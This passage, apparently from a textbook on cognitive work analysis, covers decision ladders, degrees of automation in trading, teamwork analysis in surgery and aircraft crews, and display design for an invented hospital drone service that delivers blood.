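Rasmussen and Goodstein used decision ladders to show why a division of work that seems clear in theory often fails in practice. They counted three decision makers: the operator, the computer, and the designer, whose earlier decisions are built into the equipment and training. They drew a ladder for each and marked what has to pass between them.

In one arrangement, the designer automates the emergency shutdown, and the operators try to keep the plant running within safe limits. These goals are separate, so in principle neither the designer nor the operators need to know how the other reasons. But designers rarely trust the automatic system completely, so they instruct the operators to check that it acts properly and to step in if it does not. The operators then share the designer's decision, and to judge when to override the system they need to know its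 full background, including the reasons for its design. Mistaken overrides were among the hardest things to predict in safety assessments.

In another arrangement, operators diagnose the fault and then look up the countermeasures the designer prepared for that type of event. Real events vary more than the prepared types, and equipment may be out of service for repair. Operators therefore have to adapt the instructions, which they can do safely only if they know what the designer assumed.

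Information about reasons is usually the hardest to find. Manuals describe how equipment works, but the reason for choosing it may be recorded only in the minutes of old project meetings, and the person who knew it has often changed jobs. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted designers to share their models of the plant with operators, instead of trying to prepare an answer for every event. Prepared answers tend to be trivial in common situations and wrong in rare ones. Under their proposal, a computer would apply the designers' models to live data and show where a balance is upset, and the operators would set the priorities.

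### Layering the degree of automation

Three side-by-side decision ladders describe only one division of work, so the analyst has to redraw them if the designers change it. Mazaeva and Bisantz's separate models of a camera and its automation have the same limitation, because they describe a finished product. In *Exploring Automated Trading*, a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis supervised by Catherine Burns, Li looked for a way to model systems whose degree of automation can vary.

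The method starts with an abstraction hierarchy and a decision ladder that leave out the automation. The analyst then adds a layer to each by shading the functions and steps that the automation performs. To represent a different degree of automation, the analyst changes only the shading. Li also marked the four stages on the ladder. The steps that produce the alert and the information belong to acquisition, and identifying the system state belongs to analysis. Interpreting the state and choosing a goal belong to decision, and everything on the right side of the ladder belongs to action.

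Li applied this to two kinds of financial trading. In basket trading, which has a low degree of automation, a trader wants to hold many products in fixed proportions. A few times a day, a program sorts market data and produces a "basket" of orders, which the trader checks and submits. The trader keeps all the purposes and priorities in the abstraction hierarchy and shares the lower levels with the program.

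The trend-following system is highly automated. Its algorithm tracks average prices in real time. When the 50-day average rises above the 200-day average and a second indicator also signals a chance to buy, it places ten rounds of orders for 400 to 800 shares each. The system therefore takes over functions at the top of the hierarchy, including making a profit and balancing gains against losses. The trader remains responsible for obeying the law, acting ethically and controlling costs. The trader can stop the system at any time but cannot change its buying rule while it runs.

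Li drew each decision ladder twice, once for routine trading and once for an unexpected event. In a routine basket trade, the trader starts at the goal because the proportions are already fixed, and the program then handles the information and the analysis. If the market rejects some of the orders, the trader has to find out why and decide what to do, although the trader was already making the decisions in the routine case.

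The change is much greater in trend following. In routine trading, the algorithm handles every step of the decision ladder, and the trader may not be watching. If buyers and sellers suddenly disappear, as happened in the "flash crash" of May 2010, the trader has to take over everything from observing the market to choosing a new task. The algorithm handles small fluctuations, so a problem that reaches the trader is probably harder than usual. There are also fewer ways to recover, and the trader must find out which of the algorithm's orders have already gone through.

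Earlier CWA models of automation did not make this comparison easy. With a single base model, an analyst can see which steps shift between people and automation when something goes wrong, and how many more shift at a high degree of automation than at a low one. Designers can also see from the stages which kind of automation they are adding. Separate models are still better if operators have to diagnose or repair the automation itself, because those models describe its inner workings.

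The trading models rest on limited evidence. Trading firms are secretive, so Li could not watch professional traders at work and relied instead on published descriptions, experience at a trading software company and discussions with its staff traders. For simplicity, the models assign each function to either the trader or the automation, although people and machines often share functions.

Li tested ecological displays based on the models in two experiments with a simulated trading system, each with 24 people. In the first, participants used either conventional or ecological displays, and either traded with a moderate degree of automation or looked for faults in an unfamiliar algorithm that traded by itself. The ecological displays improved neither trading nor fault detection, and they led to riskier trading decisions.

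For the second experiment, Li corrected flaws in the highly automated system and left the displays unchanged. This time people detected faults significantly better with the ecological display, but the pattern of riskier decisions remained. A good display may therefore be of little use if the automation behind it is badly designed. This comparison is suggestive at most, though, because the two experiments had different participants. Neither experiment compared layered models with ordinary ones, so the benefit could have come from ecological design in general.

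Li, Wang and Burns (2018) found in *Improved Monitoring Performance of Financial Trading Algorithms Using a Graphical Display* that a display combining conventional and ecological graphics helped people detect algorithm failures only when the two kinds of graphics gave consistent support. Designers who add an ecological display to an existing screen should probably check for conflicts between the two.

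### A rising wind at two degrees of automation

The same layering applies to the invented drone. At the low degree of automation, software collects the readings and sounds an alert. The supervisor works out how the wind affects the flight, compares the options and chooses one, and the autopilot flies the new plan. At the high degree, software predicts the reserve, picks an option and sends the drone a new flight plan after 30 seconds unless the supervisor vetoes it.

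| Stage | What the supervisor must see at the low degree | What the supervisor must see at the high degree |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Wind, battery charge, position and the urgency of the order | The same readings, with their age and source, so that a dead wind sensor stands out |
| Analysing it | How wind, charge and distance combine, and what reserve they leave | The predicted reserve, how uncertain it is, and which factors the software considered |
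| Deciding | Every available means, including the van and a battery change, and which patients are waiting | The chosen option, the rejected ones, the priorities behind the choice, and the time left for a veto |
| Acting | Whether the drone has accepted the new plan and the clinic knows about it | Which commands the software has sent, which ones the supervisor can still reverse, and how to take control |

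The right-hand column is no shorter than the middle one, even though the software handles most of the task. If the supervisor vetoes the plan, everything in the middle column is also needed, because someone still has to choose what the drone should do.

The ladder for a single drone does not show that several drones may need decisions at once. Wind affects the whole fleet, so at the high degree of automation several 30-second periods could start almost together. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to judge each plan could properly judge only one before the other periods ended. At the low degree, the drones would use up charge while waiting for decisions. The hospital could have the software keep all but the most urgent flights on the ground, so the supervisor would have fewer decisions to make at once.

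### Supervision as extra work

Human factors researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else unchanged. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”*, an article in the Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making, argues that common engineering methods for modelling systems allow this mistake. An engineer can replace a person in a diagram with a machine and the diagram will still look complete, even though someone now has the new work of making sure that the machine is working properly.

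The article offers a template for how automation should look in a model that includes this supervision. Engineers can use it to examine how people supervise an existing system or to explore options for a planned one. Its military examples are electronic warfare self-protection, in which an aircraft or other platform defends itself from weapons with equipment such as jammers, and the command of sensors and weapons on land. Such a template can reveal that nobody is assigned to supervise a machine, but experiments are needed to determine how much supervision one person can manage.

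Suppose the invented hospital gives the reserve check to software. The supervisor no longer estimates the reserve for each flight, but somebody now has to check that the weather data are current, notice when old batteries hold less charge than the figure the software uses, deal with false alarms, and judge proposed diversions. Somebody also has to practise the estimate by hand in case the software fails. A chart that lists only the original tasks would show the work saved but leave out these new tasks.

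*Modeling human automation function allocation* (2014) makes a similar distinction between taskwork, which achieves the goals of the work, and teamwork, which coordinates the people and automation doing it. Each way of dividing the taskwork creates its own teamwork. The article models an airliner's flight deck under a range of these divisions, using simulations as well as static analyses because some effects appear only in the detailed timing of events. Like a static analysis, a decision ladder misses these effects. It can show that the supervisor has to judge a diversion, but not that three diversions will arrive in the same minute.

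### A shorter analysis for vehicles that do not exist yet

A full CWA takes time, and some projects need requirements for a display before anyone has built the system. Missy Cummings's Humans and Automation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a shorter method, hybrid cognitive task analysis, which starts from a scenario and a list of mission goals. Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues, in *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, used it to design a display for one person who supervises a cargo drone and two scout drones. The scouts look for a safe route and landing site, and the cargo drone then delivers or collects supplies or people. The analysis has four steps:

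1. **Scenario task overview.** The analysts divided the mission into five phases, from assignment to the return to base, and listed 28 tasks.
2. **Event flow diagram.** They turned the tasks into a flowchart of 91 blocks, including 20 decisions. Three monitoring loops run throughout and can interrupt everything else, for instance when a drone is low on fuel.
3. **Decision ladders.** They drew a ladder for each complex decision, such as whether there is a suitable route.
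4. **Situation awareness requirements.** They listed 50 things that the operator has to perceive, understand or predict. To supervise a flight, for example, the operator has to see threats and weather along the route, understand that the route is no longer safe, and predict the effect on the schedule.

Macbeth and colleagues also changed the ladder, which in its usual form does not depend on who makes the decision. They added a symbol for steps where a person has to weigh many variables under time pressure and will probably need a computer's help. They listed possible levels of automation beside the steps of the route decision. For instance, the operator could compare routes with a "what-if" tool at level 2 or receive a recommendation at level 4. The designer makes the final choice of level. In the resulting prototype, operators can draw a route themselves, let the automation generate one,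 or modify its suggestion, so they can use different strategies. Colours on the map mark routes and landing sites as safe, unsafe or of unknown safety.

*Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions* (Massie, Nehme and Cummings, 2007) applies the method to a future warship whose crew supervises vehicles in the air, on the water and underwater while a special forces team lands in a bay. The flowcharts are organized by type of task, so the same charts apply however many vehicles there are. One of the two decision ladders is for judging whether a target is a threat. The steps are the same for a mine and a suspicious boat, but the information needed is different. The other ladder is for choosing which vehicle to move to a new task. The computer lists suitable vehicles nearby, and the operator prefers those that can stay longest, then those whose current task is no more important than the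 new one. If only one vehicle is suitable, the operator skips most of the ladder.

The analysis produced 135 information requirements in 15 groups, seven of which the operator needs at all times. It also includes a flowchart for deciding what to do next after an interruption, which a supervisor of several vehicles will need often. Each situation awareness requirement refers back to the blocks it came from, so before removing something from a crowded screen, a designer can check which decisions depend on it.

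The shorter method is limited because everything in it starts from the scenario. Analysts can add unusual events to the flowchart, but only events they have thought of. Rasmussen and Goodstein used the ladder to divide a decision into steps and the abstraction hierarchy to identify the knowledge that each step requires. Without the hierarchy, analysts have to get that knowledge from experts who are thinking about a particular mission.

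A hybrid analysis of the invented service would probably have phases for loading, take-off, flight, delivery and return. Wind and battery charge would come up under flight, and a good analyst would draw a decision ladder for diverting. The hospital van belongs to none of these phases, so it would appear only if somebody happened to mention it. In the work domain model, the analyst finds it by asking how else the hospital can transport blood. The hybrid method may still be the sensible choice for a service with well-understood missions and little time for analysis. A quick safeguard would be to sketch the top three levels of the abstraction hierarchy and ask "how?" of every function before drawing the flowchart.

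## Analysing and designing teamwork

Social organisation and cooperation analysis, the fourth phase of Cognitive Work Analysis, examines how actors can divide and coordinate work. The invented blood service has only one supervisor, but it also relies on a transfusion nurse to pack the boxes, clinic staff to unload them, and a driver to take the van when the drones cannot fly. When problems arise, they may have to take over parts of one another's work or the software's.

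### Six criteria for dividing the work

In the standard form of the fourth phase, the analyst reuses the models from the first three phases and marks on them who is responsible for what. In Vicente's example of a surgical operation, the surgeon is responsible for some regions of the work domain model and the anaesthetist for others, and this division may be different before surgery.

Rasmussen, Vicente and their colleagues identified six criteria that influence how people shift work among themselves.

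| Criterion | Question for the analyst | Invented blood service |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Who has the knowledge and skill? | The nurse can judge which patient needs blood first, and the driver cannot |
| Access to information or means | Who can see what matters and reach the controls? | Only someone at the clinic can change a battery there |
| Coordination | Which division needs the least talking and waiting? | If one person plans both the drones and the van, nobody has to phone about each change |
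| Workload | Who has time? | In a storm, the nurse could take over the supervisor's calls to the clinics |
| Safety and reliability | Does the work need a second person? | A colleague checks the label on each box before launch |
| Compliance | What do laws and policies require? | Hospital policy may reserve some medical decisions for qualified staff |

The criteria often conflict. If one person planned every flight and van trip, there would be little to coordinate, but that person could not keep up on a busy day. People resolve such conflicts as they work and may resolve the same one differently an hour later.

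### What critics found missing

Vicente's 1999 book left the fourth phase largely unspecified, so analysts improvised. Some mapped responsibilities over the work domain, and others linked several people's decision ladders. Ashoori argued in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Collaboration in Teamwork Environments*, that CWA had successfully modelled the work of single operators but gave too little guidance on teams. In particular, analysts needed more help identifying the constraints team members share, the team's strategies, and the social skills its members need.

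Naikar and Ben Elix raise a different objection in *Integrated System Design*. They argue that the fourth phase of CWA is descriptive, although the method is supposed to be formative. The founding books on CWA include the idea that teams reorganise themselves, but their fourth phase describes divisions of work that analysts have observed, or consider reasonable, in recurring situations such as surgery. The first phase covers events that nobody has foreseen, and much of that benefit is lost if the analyst then assigns work only for familiar events.

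Naikar and Elix distinguish between changes in behaviour, when people do their own work differently, and changes in structure, when the team changes who does what. They think standard CWA supports changes in behaviour much better. Suppose the blood service's designers gave the nurse a screen for packing boxes, because that is the nurse's job on a normal day. Even if the screen were excellent for packing, the supervisor could not pass the calls to clinics to the nurse during a storm, because the nurse could not see where the drones were.

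The same problem arises when designers develop displays, teams and training separately. A team design may allow two people to swap jobs while their displays do not, or the displays may allow it but nobody has trained for it.

### Team CWA in a birthing unit

Ashoori and Catherine Burns developed Team CWA, which supplements the standard method by considering the team throughout the analysis instead of in one phase. *Team cognitive work analysis* (2013) describes the Team CWA versions of the first two phases. Ashoori's thesis drew on two weeks of observation in the labour and delivery department of The Ottawa Hospital and fifteen weeks at an IBM software group.

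A 2014 study applies the whole method to teams performing caesarean sections in the birthing unit of a 1,000-bed hospital. The researchers observed the unit for 31 hours and followed each patient from admission until she had recovered and left. They concentrated on the operations, which last 45 to 90 minutes and require close coordination. Each surgical team combines smaller teams of obstetricians, anaesthetists, nurses and paediatricians, with members ranging from novices to experts.

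To model the work domain, the researchers kept the entries and links of an ordinary abstraction hierarchy and marked which of five groups each constraint affects. The groups shared many values and purposes, but conflicts could arise where they needed the same equipment or had to coordinate their processes. Researchers who study cooperation call something that passes between communities a "boundary object". It needs careful design because people with different training and habits will use it, and it has to be available to the right person at the right time. An ordinary hierarchy would include a boundary object but would not show who has to share it.

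The second phase contributed most to understanding how the team works. In the decision ladder for a routine newborn examination, the baby's arrival is the alert. The paediatric team takes measurements, finds the baby healthy and moves straight to documenting the result. In an emergency, the team can't take this shortcut and has to diagnose a more complex problem and compare options under time pressure. The ladder shows how the reasoning changes, but not how team members share it.

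Each decision wheel represents a team. Each slice represents a member and contains that member's decision ladder, and lines between the ladders show who communicates or works with whom. In the routine case, the paediatric team starts observing the baby, and the circulating nurses, who work outside the sterile area, help to complete the assessment. The nurses divide the observations among themselves, and one reports to the paediatrician. The paediatric team then decides whether the baby needs special care.

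The wheels also show which steps people take together and which they take at different times. This matters for design because someone who receives information later may need a written record of it.

To show tasks that happen at the same time, the researchers adapted the contextual activity template, a grid of situations and functions developed by Naikar's group. The adapted version shows that the obstetric team, the anaesthetist and the scrub nurse are still operating on the mother while the paediatric team and circulating nurses assess the baby. Anyone who wants to move a nurse from one group to the other can see which function would have one fewer person.

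In the third phase, the researchers compared how the team coordinates in routine and emergency situations. In an emergency, coordination becomes tighter and more centralised, and the leader of the emergency paediatric team plays a larger part. In the last phase, they listed social competencies alongside the usual technical ones, since a team needs some people who can lead, others who take direction well, and others who communicate fluently.

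The researchers concluded that Team CWA revealed more about the team than standard CWA. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two sets of models that they built themselves. Independent analysts did not try both methods on the same team, so some of the gain may have come from spending more time on teamwork. The researchers also had no particular design problem to solve and built no display or training programme from the models, so they could not test whether the extra information helps a surgical team work better.

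They acknowledged using CWA descriptively here, to explain how teams work. The emergency models broaden the analysis, but a known type of emergency is still a recurring situation, so Naikar and Elix's objection applies to those models too.

### Formal and informal organisation on an aircraft carrier

Naikar and Elix relied on field studies of teams that reorganise themselves, including a study of aircraft carriers. In 1984, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that do hazardous work every day but have few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the political scientist Todd La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, arranged fieldwork on two US Navy carriers for a team that included the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin.

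In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity their group had studied, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. Formally, an aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy of ranks, clear chains of command and strong means of enforcing authority. The researchers had expected the crew to run the ship strictly by the rules, and were surprised by how flexibly people worked from day to day.

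During complex operations, the crew switched from its hierarchy to a much flatter organisation. Lower-ranking people who had the necessary information made critical decisions themselves when events on the flight deck happened too quickly for them to ask their superiors. No plan specified when the change would happen or who would then do what. Many senior people could do several jobs besides their own, so the crew could organise itself differently each time.

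A planner could hardly have written these arrangements down in advance. Rochlin and colleagues judge that a modern aircraft carrier is so complex that nobody on or off the ship can know the content and order of every task.

Naikar and Elix found a similar pattern in Bigley and Roberts's study of a large American fire department, which also has a formal hierarchy and detailed procedures. The first captain to reach a fire takes command, at least temporarily, and organises the crews as they arrive. Roles appear and disappear as the fire changes, and senior officers may let a lower-ranking expert decide. If the approach fails, the commander withdraws the team and regroups. Surgical teams also redistribute tasks during operations, for instance when an anaesthetist helps the scrub nurse because the circulating nurse is busy.

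These studies show that experienced teams reorganise in several kinds of work. They provide weaker evidence that reorganising keeps the work safe, because the researchers observed successful organisations and did not compare them with similar ones that kept to the hierarchy. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that flight operations are only one part of a carrier, which also has to navigate, handle weapons, and house and feed six thousand people. The informal organisation on the flight deck may not be typical of the rest of the ship. Still, the crews clearly relied on reorganising, and a designer who gives each person only what the official job requires could make it harder.

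### The diagram of work organisation possibilities

Naikar and Elix wanted a model that leaves room for such changes without having to predict them. They noticed that the six criteria not only influence how people share the work at a given moment but also rule out some divisions altogether. Someone without a window cannot look for a ship by eye, however busy everyone else is. An analyst who finds all such limits has identified the divisions that remain possible, including those for events nobody has imagined.

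The analyst builds the diagram in three steps:

1. **List the work demands.** These are the things that the work requires of the actors, and ideally they come from the first three phases. If time is short, work domain analysis alone can provide them, because it does not depend on particular events.
2. **Apply the six criteria to each demand.** The analyst keeps only limits that hold in every situation.
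3. **List what each actor can do.** The resulting diagram shows every actor with the demands for which that actor can be responsible.

Most firm limits come from compliance, safety, access and competence, and rarely from coordination or workload. People usually try to keep coordination simple, but may accept more of it to relieve an overloaded colleague. They may also accept a high workload for a while if the alternative is worse.

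Naikar and Elix applied the method to a future maritime surveillance aircraft for the Royal Australian Air Force. They needed no criteria beyond the original six, as was also the case in an earlier study of an airborne early warning aircraft. Regulations require the captain to be one of the flying crew, so only the flying crew can authorise work such as arming weapons. One person could pilot the aircraft, but safety requires two. Only people on the flight deck or at the two observer stations have windows and can sight targets directly. Six workstations in the cabin have the controls for four sensor systems, including radar. Coordination would be simplest if one person operated all the sensors, but that person would need too much training and have too much to do.

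Each limit still leaves many options. If *n* actors can do a task, alone or together, there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to assign it. There are three ways to assign the lookout to two pilots (either one or both), and 15 ways to assign it to the four window stations. If an electrical fault disabled the sensors, the crew could also put extra people at the windows.

The whole aircraft has roughly 10²⁷ possible divisions of work. The number is this large because the options for each demand multiply. If each of fifteen demands could be assigned to any combination of the six workstations, there would be 63¹⁵ possible divisions, or about 10²⁷.

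Designers don't have to examine all these possibilities; they need only make sure that each actor has what it needs to meet every demand on its list. Displays should cover all the work a person can take on, not only their usual work. Simulators should let trainees share work in the same ways as on the aircraft.

This flexibility could overload people with information and training. For jobs that require a lot of learning, Naikar and Elix suggest that a newcomer could start as deputy to a more senior crew member and learn gradually. Decision aids could reduce the effort of some tasks, and a better room layout could make it easier to talk. Crew members' displays could also overlap without being identical. These proposals are sensible, but each has drawbacks, and the diagram does not help designers decide how much flexibility is worth those drawbacks.

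### Adding a drone to a patrol aircraft

In a later case study, *Designing for Adaptation in Workers' Individual Behaviours and Collective Structures*, Elix and Naikar addressed that choice more directly by considering who should operate a drone that the crew of a P-8A patrol aircraft would launch in flight. They took the work demands from a work domain analysis and an analysis of activities between leaving the hangar and returning to it, then applied the six criteria.

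The people at the six workstations could pilot the drone and use its sensor to find targets. The two people on the flight deck could use the sensor but not pilot the drone. The two observers could use the sensor only if designers gave their stations tactical displays.

The simplest solutions were to let everyone operate the drone or to allow only one or two people to do so. Elix and Naikar compared the crew roles in more detail, and each had drawbacks.

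| Role | Reasons to give this person the drone | Reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Senior tactical commander | Best placed to choose the release point; knows how to use an aircraft tactically | Could lose sight of the wider operation while concentrating on the drone |
| Junior tactical commander | Can navigate, communicate and release the drone; has less need to follow the whole operation | Has less tactical experience; would have to coordinate more with others |
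| Acoustic sensor operators | Understand the target's behaviour well; can share their workload | Might lose track of the target while operating the drone |
| Other sensor operators, such as radar | Have the lowest workload; know about collision avoidance | Least experienced; cannot navigate an aircraft |

None of these people was competent to fly an aircraft, so the design had to include training. Elix and Naikar connected the drone work to training and career progression, citing the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. He found that naval navigators move through a series of jobs during their careers, so team members' expertise overlaps and they can learn on the job.

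The diagram shows the six workstations from which the drone could be piloted, but the comparison shows why an analyst should not treat this as a finished team design. A designer still has to consider who normally sits at each workstation, what else they are doing and what they would have to learn.

Elix and Naikar judged the project by its impact, uniqueness and feasibility. The air force accepted the design for further development, and the analysts finished within their schedule, budget and staffing limits. The customer's acceptance is meaningful because many analyses never influence a design, but it does not establish whether crews would find more targets or cope better when equipment fails. Naikar and Elix had called for experiments or case studies to validate the diagram, and this project provided a case study.

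### Counting the divisions in the blood service

In the invented blood service, a person, a machine or both together could do each of the five functions, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible ways to divide the work. The hospital then applies the limits in the table.

| Function | Who can do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the urgency of orders | A person, or both | Medical policy requires a person to take part |
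| Choosing emergency landing sites | A person, or both | The hospital wants human judgement about people on the ground |
| Avoiding collisions | The machine | People would react too slowly |
| Assigning drones to orders | A person, the machine, or both | No fixed limit |
| Checking the energy reserve | A person, the machine, or both | No fixed limit |

If ranking urgency and choosing landing sites each require a person, two options remain for each function, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 divisions. If collision avoidance is also left to the machine alone, the number falls to 2 × 2 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 36.

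The count only illustrates the idea. A service with 36 possible divisions of work is not necessarily twice as adaptable as one with 18, and some of the 36 would be poor choices on most days. In one of them, the supervisor does everything except avoid collisions. That might be fine at night with one drone in the air but unworkable with six in a rising wind. The analyst still cannot exclude this division, because it could be the best one available if the software fails.

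The word "both" also covers different arrangements. The software could suggest a landing site for the supervisor to approve, or the supervisor could choose one and have the software check that the drone can reach it. These arrangements require different displays, and the better one in an emergency may depend on how many seconds are left.

Counting "a person" as one actor also leaves out the rest of the team. The transfusion nurse is at least as qualified as the supervisor to rank orders. If the nurse can also do it, there are six ways to rank orders instead of two: the nurse, the supervisor or both, each with or without the software. This triples the total number of ways to divide the work.

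When the wind endangers several flights at once, the supervisor can concentrate on the drones while the nurse decides which patients can wait. To make that decision, the nurse needs to see the orders, the expected delivery times and any flights that are about to turn back. The nurse also has to practise the task before the first storm.

### Machines as members of the team

Naikar and Elix treat automated systems as actors, as Rasmussen and Vicente did, so the assignment software can have a list in the diagram, as the nurse does. Competence and access are fairly easy criteria to apply to the software, because an analyst can check whether it has a wind forecast and permission to change a flight plan.

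Workload is harder to handle, because a diagram that lists only the original five functions would leave out the work of supervising the software and so repeat the substitution myth. Adding "checking the software" to the list of work demands would help, although that demand would exist only in divisions that use the software.

A judgement that an actor "can" do something is also less certain when the actor is a machine. Range software that does not account for wind is reliable only in still air, but a simple entry in the diagram would suggest that it can always take over. People have limits too, but a nurse who is unsure can often recognise this and ask for help. For software, the analyst should record the conditions under which the entry holds, and designers should make sure the supervisor can tell when those conditions no longer apply.

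The diagram helps find functions without a backup. In the blood service, collision avoidance appears on only one list. If the software fails in flight, nobody can take over, and a manual control on the supervisor's screen would not fix this because people are too slow. The hospital could instead keep the drones apart by height or departure time, so they seldom need to avoid each other.

It is less clear how a mixed team would change from one division of work to another. On the carriers, people knew several jobs and could see when a colleague needed help. Software can take part in such a change only if designers give it ways to accept work, report when it cannot handle the work, and hand work back in a state a person can use. Naikar and Elix leave the choice of division to people, arguing that only people can take ownership of a problem. But choosing takes attention, and the supervisor may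 have little to spare when the team most needs to reorganise.

Team CWA needs more development to cover software. A decision wheel could easily include a slice for software, since the decision ladder already covers machines. The social competencies are harder to apply to software, because the birthing unit study defined them for people. Taking direction well might mean that software follows a changed instruction without delay, but a designer would have to define and test this.

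Both methods at least deal with more than one person and one machine. Naikar, Brady and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* that current models of people working with automation tend to assume such a pair, whereas the response to a wildfire or a pandemic involves several dispersed teams and many technologies.

The published applications provide little direct evidence about teams of people and machines. The birthing unit study concerned people, and in the two aircraft studies the actors were crew members at their stations. The P-8A crew would operate the drone as equipment rather than share work with it as a colleague. Elix and Naikar planned to extend the diagram to teams of human and artificial agents. This extension is reasonable for listing what machines can do, but largely untested for how people and machines hand work to each other.

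### Using both methods

Team CWA spreads the analysis of teamwork over several phases, while the diagram is a separate tool for the fourth phase, but this difference has little practical importance. The developers of Team CWA consider it moot whether analysts group their models under the fourth phase, and they adopted the contextual activity template from Naikar's group.

The diagram mainly shows who could do a task, and a decision wheel mainly shows what those people have to tell one another while doing it. In the invented service, the diagram would show that clinic staff can change a battery, but not that the supervisor has to know, before the drone has gone too far to turn back, whether somebody is available to do it.

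The earlier figures for the service give this handover a deadline. With 32 minutes of usable charge, and ground speeds of 50 and 90 km/h in a 20 km/h wind, the farthest point from which a drone can return with the required reserve is

(32/60) ÷ (1/50 + 1/90) ≈ 17.1 km

from the hospital. If the drone flies out against the wind, it reaches that point after about 20 minutes. With the wind behind it, it gets there after about 11 minutes, so the clinic has roughly half as long to reply. A decision wheel would show the call and the reply, and the analyst would have to add the time limit.

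For a planned service, it is better to start with the diagram, because it can be drawn without a team to observe. The hospital could then draw decision wheels for the few handovers in which a delay would be dangerous, such as the battery change, and rehearse those handovers with the nurse, the supervisor and the clinic staff. A rehearsal might show that the clinic's phone is at the front desk, while the only person who can change a battery is usually outside at the landing pad.

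## Designing a display for supervising several drones

On 1 December 2026, US Air Force Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey warned a conference panel that "we risk drowning people in the data" when pilots direct drone wingmen (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). These drones, which the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, will fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from the cockpit. The Air Force plans to have at least 500 of them by 2032. It is still unclear how many each pilot will direct, and past proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter.

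Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be simple even in a complex battle, and offers the phone as a model because it is complex inside but easy to use. Phone users rarely need to know what is going on inside the phone, but someone supervising drones needs to know how wind, charge and distance interact, at least when a flight is in trouble. An ecological display therefore keeps these relationships on the screen.

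### From the model to the screen

An abstraction hierarchy helps designers decide what to put on a display, but not how the display should look. Some designers call the move from content to appearance the "creative gap" because no set procedure covers it. Designers can narrow this gap in four steps: choosing which links to show, finding the equations behind them, giving each one a visual form, and removing clutter.

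Fuchs and colleagues built on Amelink's work at Delft to make a small hierarchy for four surveillance drones, and chose a single chain of links from it. Battery level and wind determine how far each drone can still fly. This range limits the joint mission plan, which gives each drone its part of the search, and the plan determines coverage, the ground the cameras will see. The chain combines an internal constraint (battery level) with an external one (wind), and operators cannot easily work out how either affects coverage.

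The researchers then compared this chain with SmartUAV's existing control station. The station showed where all the drones had been, but the planned route of only one drone at a time. It showed the battery's voltage, which is a poor guide to the remaining charge, and nothing about range or wind. Operators had to make the connections in their heads.

A link in the hierarchy records only that wind affects range. To draw the link, designers need to know by how much. Fuchs and colleagues calculated how much energy each flight plan would use and how much charge would be left at each waypoint, and then gave the results these visual forms:

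- **Coverage:** light shading marks ground that the cameras will see, and dark shading marks ground they have already seen. A hole in the shading marks a part that the drone cannot reach.
- **Waypoints:** a drone can reach a white waypoint and return to base. It can reach a yellow one but not return, and it cannot reach a red one at all.
- **Charge:** a column for each drone shows its present charge, with dashed lines for the charge expected at later waypoints. A line below zero shows how much energy is missing.
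- **Range:** a circle shows how far a drone could fly from its current position or from a waypoint. Wind shifts the circle downwind.

The display hides the range circles until the operator asks for them, which keeps the map readable. It also colours routes conservatively, turning the whole line to an unreachable waypoint red even if the drone could fly most of the way.

### How far a drone can fly and return

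In the invented blood service, the most useful chain for the supervisor runs from battery and wind through transport to delivery. Suppose that the designers now have measured figures for the drones. They cruise at 20 m/s (72 km/h, slightly faster than the earlier estimate), can fly for 40 minutes and must land with 20 per cent of their charge. This leaves 32 minutes, or 1,920 seconds, of usable flight. With usable time *T*, airspeed *v* and a wind *w* along the route, the farthest that a drone can fly out and back is

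*d* = *T*(*v*² − *w*²) ÷ 2*v*

In still air, this gives 1,920 × 20 ÷ 2 = 19,200 m, or 19.2 km. In a 5 m/s wind, it gives 1,920 × (400 − 25) ÷ 40 = 18,000 m, or 18.0 km. The farthest clinic, at 18.5 km, is within reach in still air but not in this wind, whether the headwind comes on the way out or back. A drone sent there in that wind would land with about 7 minutes of charge instead of the required 8.

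The equation squares the wind speed, so a 5 m/s wind takes 1.2 km off the reach and a 10 m/s wind takes off 4.8 km. The farthest clinic drops out of reach at about 3.8 m/s, only a gentle breeze. The limit also depends on the wind's direction. If the 5 m/s wind blows straight across the route, the limit is 18.6 km and the clinic is just within reach.

These figures don't include the extra energy needed for climbing and landing, or the effects of gusts and the weight of the blood. The real limits would be shorter, and engineers would have to measure them before anyone relied on the display.

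A constraint display would draw the limit as a closed line on the map around the hospital. On a calm day, the line is a circle with a radius of 19.2 km. In the 5 m/s wind, it becomes an ellipse that lies 18.0 km from the hospital along the wind and 18.6 km across it. The supervisor can see which clinics are inside the line without arithmetic. A fainter line, 22.5 km from the hospital along the wind, could mark where a drone would come back with an empty battery. A flight to a place between the two lines is possible but breaks the hospital's rule, and a supervisor may need to know this when a patient is bleeding.

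A clinic outside the line can still get blood. The range circle that Fuchs and colleagues used is for one-way flights, and a drone could fly 28.8 km straight into this wind on its usable charge. It can easily make the delivery if someone at the clinic can change the battery. The display could colour the clinic yellow and show next to it whether a trained person is on duty and how long the van would take.

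The supervisor could also use the lines to find the cause of a problem, because wind affects every drone and an ageing battery affects only one. If a battery lasted 36 minutes instead of 40, with 8 minutes still kept in reserve, the drone's reach in still air would fall to 16.8 km, a bigger loss than the 5 m/s wind causes.

Six drones with two lines each would fill the map. The display could normally show one line, for the drone next to leave, and add another only when the supervisor selects a drone or when one falls well short of the others. A sharp line would also suggest more precision than the weather data support. If the wind is between 4 and 6 m/s, the limit along the wind is between 17.5 and 18.4 km, so a blurred band would be more accurate.

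### Testing the surveillance display

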